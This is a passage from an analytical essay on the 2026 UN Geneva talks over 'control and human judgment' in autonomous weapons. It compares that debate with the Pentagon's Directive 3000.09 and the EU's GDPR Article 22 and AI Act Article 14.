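Israel welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the old phrase, as a single concept, could easily be read as requiring continuing human control while the weapon operates. He thought people could exercise judgement when designing the weapon, choosing its settings and planning the mission. The United Kingdom also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs to stay within the law.

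Pakistan's delegate objected that only a human being could take these measures, which involve deciding how large an area a weapon may search, for how long, and whether to switch it off. If the text attached "human" only to "judgment", a reader might infer that "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) similarly recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the next sentence made it clear that human beings exercise the control.

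The ambiguity Pakistan saw is real, although Greece's answer is grammatically reasonable. Engineers do call software that keeps a drone inside a boundary a "control". A government could therefore claim to satisfy both halves of the phrase by citing such software as the control and a lawyer's approval of the design as the human judgment.

### What a person must be able to do after launch

The delegates had a more important disagreement about timing. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack's expected effects would comply with the law. Norway thought this implied that a decision before launch would always be enough. Its delegate pointed out that the law of war requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change.

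Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could do it in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway denied that the proposal required constant direct control. It took the proposal to mean that if the law demands a fresh judgement at some point, somebody must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

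Pakistan drew the clearest distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has obeyed it, whatever the weapon then does.

Suppose the commander using the radar-seeking munition checks every known radar on the coast before a nine-hour flight and finds that all of them are on military sites. In the seventh hour, the enemy drives one of them into the school playground. The commander might still satisfy a rule about care, if nine hours was a reasonable time to choose, but probably not Norway's rule, because circumstances had changed and the commander had no means of responding. Israel objected even to the chair's weaker wording because it might require a human determination for each use, which in Israel's view the law does not demand.

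The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between these, saying that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, though the law does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. This position avoids Singapore's objection, because an air-defence gun that can fire only at incoming shells has limited effects even if nobody can intervene. It also excludes Wood's gunman, who fires blindly into the air.

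Several delegations wanted firmer language about what armies would have to do. Nigeria did not want the word "indirectly" to permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross asked the chair to restore a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself. Norway explained that once a weapon reached the limit, a commander would have to authorise it again before it continued. An inspector could check such a limit from a log, but nobody could check a term like "context-appropriate" that way. Even the Red Cross, though, asked only for this type of limit, not for a specific number.

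By 3 September, a revised draft included the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on the factors people should consider. Sri Lanka's delegate said this would turn a legal duty into an "operational preference", according to that day's United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, feared that governments could now read the practical measures as an "optional menu". Israel, Canada and others had argued that the measures should be optional, for armies to use where they suit the circumstances.

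### What the experts agreed

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records the chair telling diplomats the following week that the report contained a requirement of control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". He called the result monumental. Austria's delegate said it was well below her country's expectations, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

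Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those who weakened the text. The final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch also says the text covers only international humanitarian law. This reading may be too pessimistic, because the chair's wording is broader and Norway had understood a similar American proposal to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

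Reliability and predictability are standards of capability. The governments that trimmed the text therefore removed some of its language on both control and capability, rather than replacing control with a stricter capability test.

The group did agree on which weapons it was discussing, after years of failing to. The characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair recorded how the group understood the phrase "specific group of targets". A particular enemy formation is such a group if the people planning the attack have identified it. If they have only given the weapon a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which tanks to attack, they have not chosen a specific group, and the weapon remains within the characterisation. This fits the definition of an autonomous system fairly well, because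 it depends on who chose what the weapon hits.

The agreement also presents control as a necessary means of complying with the law of war. Complying requires more than keeping deaths low, since the law also forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered, however useful their deaths might be. But if a machine complied perfectly without human control, the stated reason for control would disappear. A defender of control could reply that the law requires people to make certain judgements, so no machine could comply on their behalf. Norway argued roughly this, and Israel denied it. The adopted phrase is compatible with both views.

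Türkiye joined the consensus on human control on the understanding that it created no new obligations. Before the adoption, its delegate put on record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### Reasons behind the positions

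The week after the experts finished, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control is an important element in complying with the law. It said that each state should decide on the form of that control, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harmful effects of fighting, which is Arkin's argument without his conditions. A government that takes this position can endorse human control without giving anything up, because it decides for itself whether it has that control.

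The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as critical advances. It wanted the next stage to explain how existing law applies to these weapons and what states should do to comply. It also proposed that governments voluntarily tell one another about their practice to build confidence.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a binding treaty and two additions to the draft. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to be triggered by the presence of people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard but, unlike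 a tank, it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

That is an argument about harm, and so is most of the Red Cross's case for banning weapons that target people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would reduce the worry about combat, but not the worry about criminals. The working paper ends with a call for states to ensure that humans, not machines, govern the future of warfare, which sounds more like a claim about control itself, but the two proposed rules do not depend on it.

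The campaigners want similar bans but argue in more moral terms. In Human Rights Watch (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, the director of Stop Killer Robots warns that these weapons could undermine human dignity as well as the protection of civilians. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has said that letting fully autonomous weapons kill would cross "a moral red line". People who hold this view have a reason to object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Whether that reason is a good one depends on the arguments about respect, which a vote in Geneva can't settle.

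Panama's delegate said during the expert session that human control is also necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime. Diplomats therefore defended the same few words as a way to protect civilians, identify culprits and keep people at the centre of decisions about force. They did not need to rank these purposes, because no sentence they were discussing made the purposes conflict.

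### Two more years

The review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. The three campaign groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, while the United States had proposed five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

Support for negotiations had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the convention. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 members, a majority of the convention's membership. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The 163 votes are not directly comparable with the earlier counts, because supporting a resolution in the General Assembly commits a government to much less than supporting a mandate to draft a treaty.

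In the early hours of 21 November the members agreed to give the experts two more years. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Anews, their work covers how to apply and implement international humanitarian law for these weapons, along with other possible measures.

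Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The Red Cross regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are accurate. Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, Russia and the United States will be able to block it.

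Stop Killer Robots has suggested that governments could also work through the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In December 2025, the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons, which is broader than anything the experts could agree on. A treaty written there could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

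### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has had its own rule since 2012, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. The directive is a policy, not a statute. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it is the source of the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment."

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. American officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. They also said that human judgement over the use of force means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include manual control of it. This position is very close to Wood's account of limits set before launch.

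The directive gives much of the control to the institution. Senior officials must review a weapon before the department formally develops it and again before soldiers receive it, unless the weapon is exempt, as certain operator-supervised defences are. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing, and one of its stated purposes is to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Much of the directive therefore consists of capability and harm standards, with human judgement as a further condition on the design.

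Opponents of autonomous weapons will find these reviews inadequate, since a weapon could pass them all and then kill people whom no one had considered individually. But the directive does require some officials to examine the weapon and decide about it with time to think, which the Patriot crew in 2003 did not have. It provides a good deal of control over which weapons exist and much less over what a weapon does when it is used.

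### A refusal based on reliability

People can also reach the campaigners' conclusion without valuing control. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Defense Department use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main reason was that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence, but said they would need safeguards that do not yet exist.

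Amodei's argument is mainly about capability, but it also reflects a concern for harm, since an unreliable weapon puts soldiers and civilians at risk. For now it supports the same policy as Asaro's argument that no level of performance would be enough. If the models became reliable and the safeguards existed, Amodei would lose his stated reason for refusing, but Asaro's argument would still apply.

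A list of people who oppose fully autonomous weapons is poor evidence of how many people value human control. Asking each of them what would change their mind would be more informative. Someone who answers "a lower error rate" is worried about capability or harm. Many people would probably give more than one answer, and some have never had to consider the question because the machines have not been good enough.

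### A right to a human decision

Civilian law in Europe comes closer to treating control as something people can claim for themselves. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

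The applicant does not have to show that the computer made a mistake, and she has the same right even if it correctly predicted that she can't repay the loan. This is hard to explain if the right exists only to prevent harm, and it resembles Susienka's idea that people are owed a human decision even when the machine is right. But the regulation's preamble also mentions errors and discrimination, so preventing harm was one of its purposes.

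There are large exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if she explicitly consents, and a law may also authorise automation. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, which in effect gives her a right to a human afterwards, on request. The consent exception fits the view that a person can give up her claim to a human decider. The contract exception fits it less well, because the company's convenience can outweigh her wishes. Legislators who thought a human decision mattered very much would be unlikely to allow that.

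In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". The case began when a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the details secret. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only calculated scores and the lenders made the decisions.

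The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the protection would have had a gap, because the lender would decide without knowing how the score came about, and the agency, which did know, would not count as having decided anything. The official who could not say why an algorithm had flagged Eyal Weizman was in much the same position as the lender.

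Under the ruling, how much the machine's output determines the result matters more than who formally decides. Douer and Meyer's formula could help provide evidence of this, since it measures how far a lender's decisions depart from the scores. But the court did not say how much influence is too much. A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score blindly, or it may have reviewed each file and agreed.

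### Oversight as a safety device

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Designers must therefore make possible nearly all the powers that make up control.

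Article 14 also states the purpose of this oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". This makes control a means to other ends. But fundamental rights cover more than protection from death and injury, and the EU's own charter of rights begins with dignity. Somebody who thinks that a wholly automated decision violates dignity could therefore argue that human oversight prevents that harm, although Article 14 does not make this argument itself.

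One of its rules is plainly about accuracy. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, generally nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second person may notice that the match is wrong, but doesn't make the process more respectful to the suspect.

A postponement that became law in July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the munition over the coast.

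The table compares the reasons in these texts by asking what would be left of them if a machine never made a mistake.

| Text | What control is for | Would the reason survive a faultless machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' report of September 2026 | Compliance with the law that applies in war | Only if that law requires a person to judge |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over force, and fewer unintended attacks | Partly, since the demand for judgement is separate from the demand for testing |
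| Article 22 | A person's power to avoid or contest an automated decision | Yes, subject to the exceptions |
| Article 14 | Less risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | Only if being judged by a machine alone violates a right |

### What agreement on the words shows

No government at the September session argued that machines should use force without any human control, and a week later even Russia called human control important. If governments thought the idea was nonsense, some would probably have tried to delete it rather than argue over which adjective to attach to it. They also spent days debating whether people must be able to act after launch, which suggests that they understood the difference well.

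But governments agreed on the phrase "control and human judgment" without settling that question. Israel could accept it because people can exercise both before a mission, and Norway could accept it because it expected the surrounding paragraphs to preserve a human role. If an army launched the munition over the coast for nine hours and cited the report, some governments would agree with it and others would be appalled. The delegates also never had to say how many extra deaths they would accept to keep an officer in charge. A government that believes it already has enough control could agree to the phrase without accepting any.

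Vague words can be useful when a court can clarify them. "Solely" was vague too, but five years after the regulation took effect, an applicant who wanted an explanation of her credit score got a court to give the word a more definite meaning. She could do this because the EU has a court whose rulings bind its members. The weapons convention has no such court. If a protocol includes "control and human judgment" without a list of firm duties, each army will mostly interpret the phrase for itself, and the villagers near the school will have nowhere to take their case.
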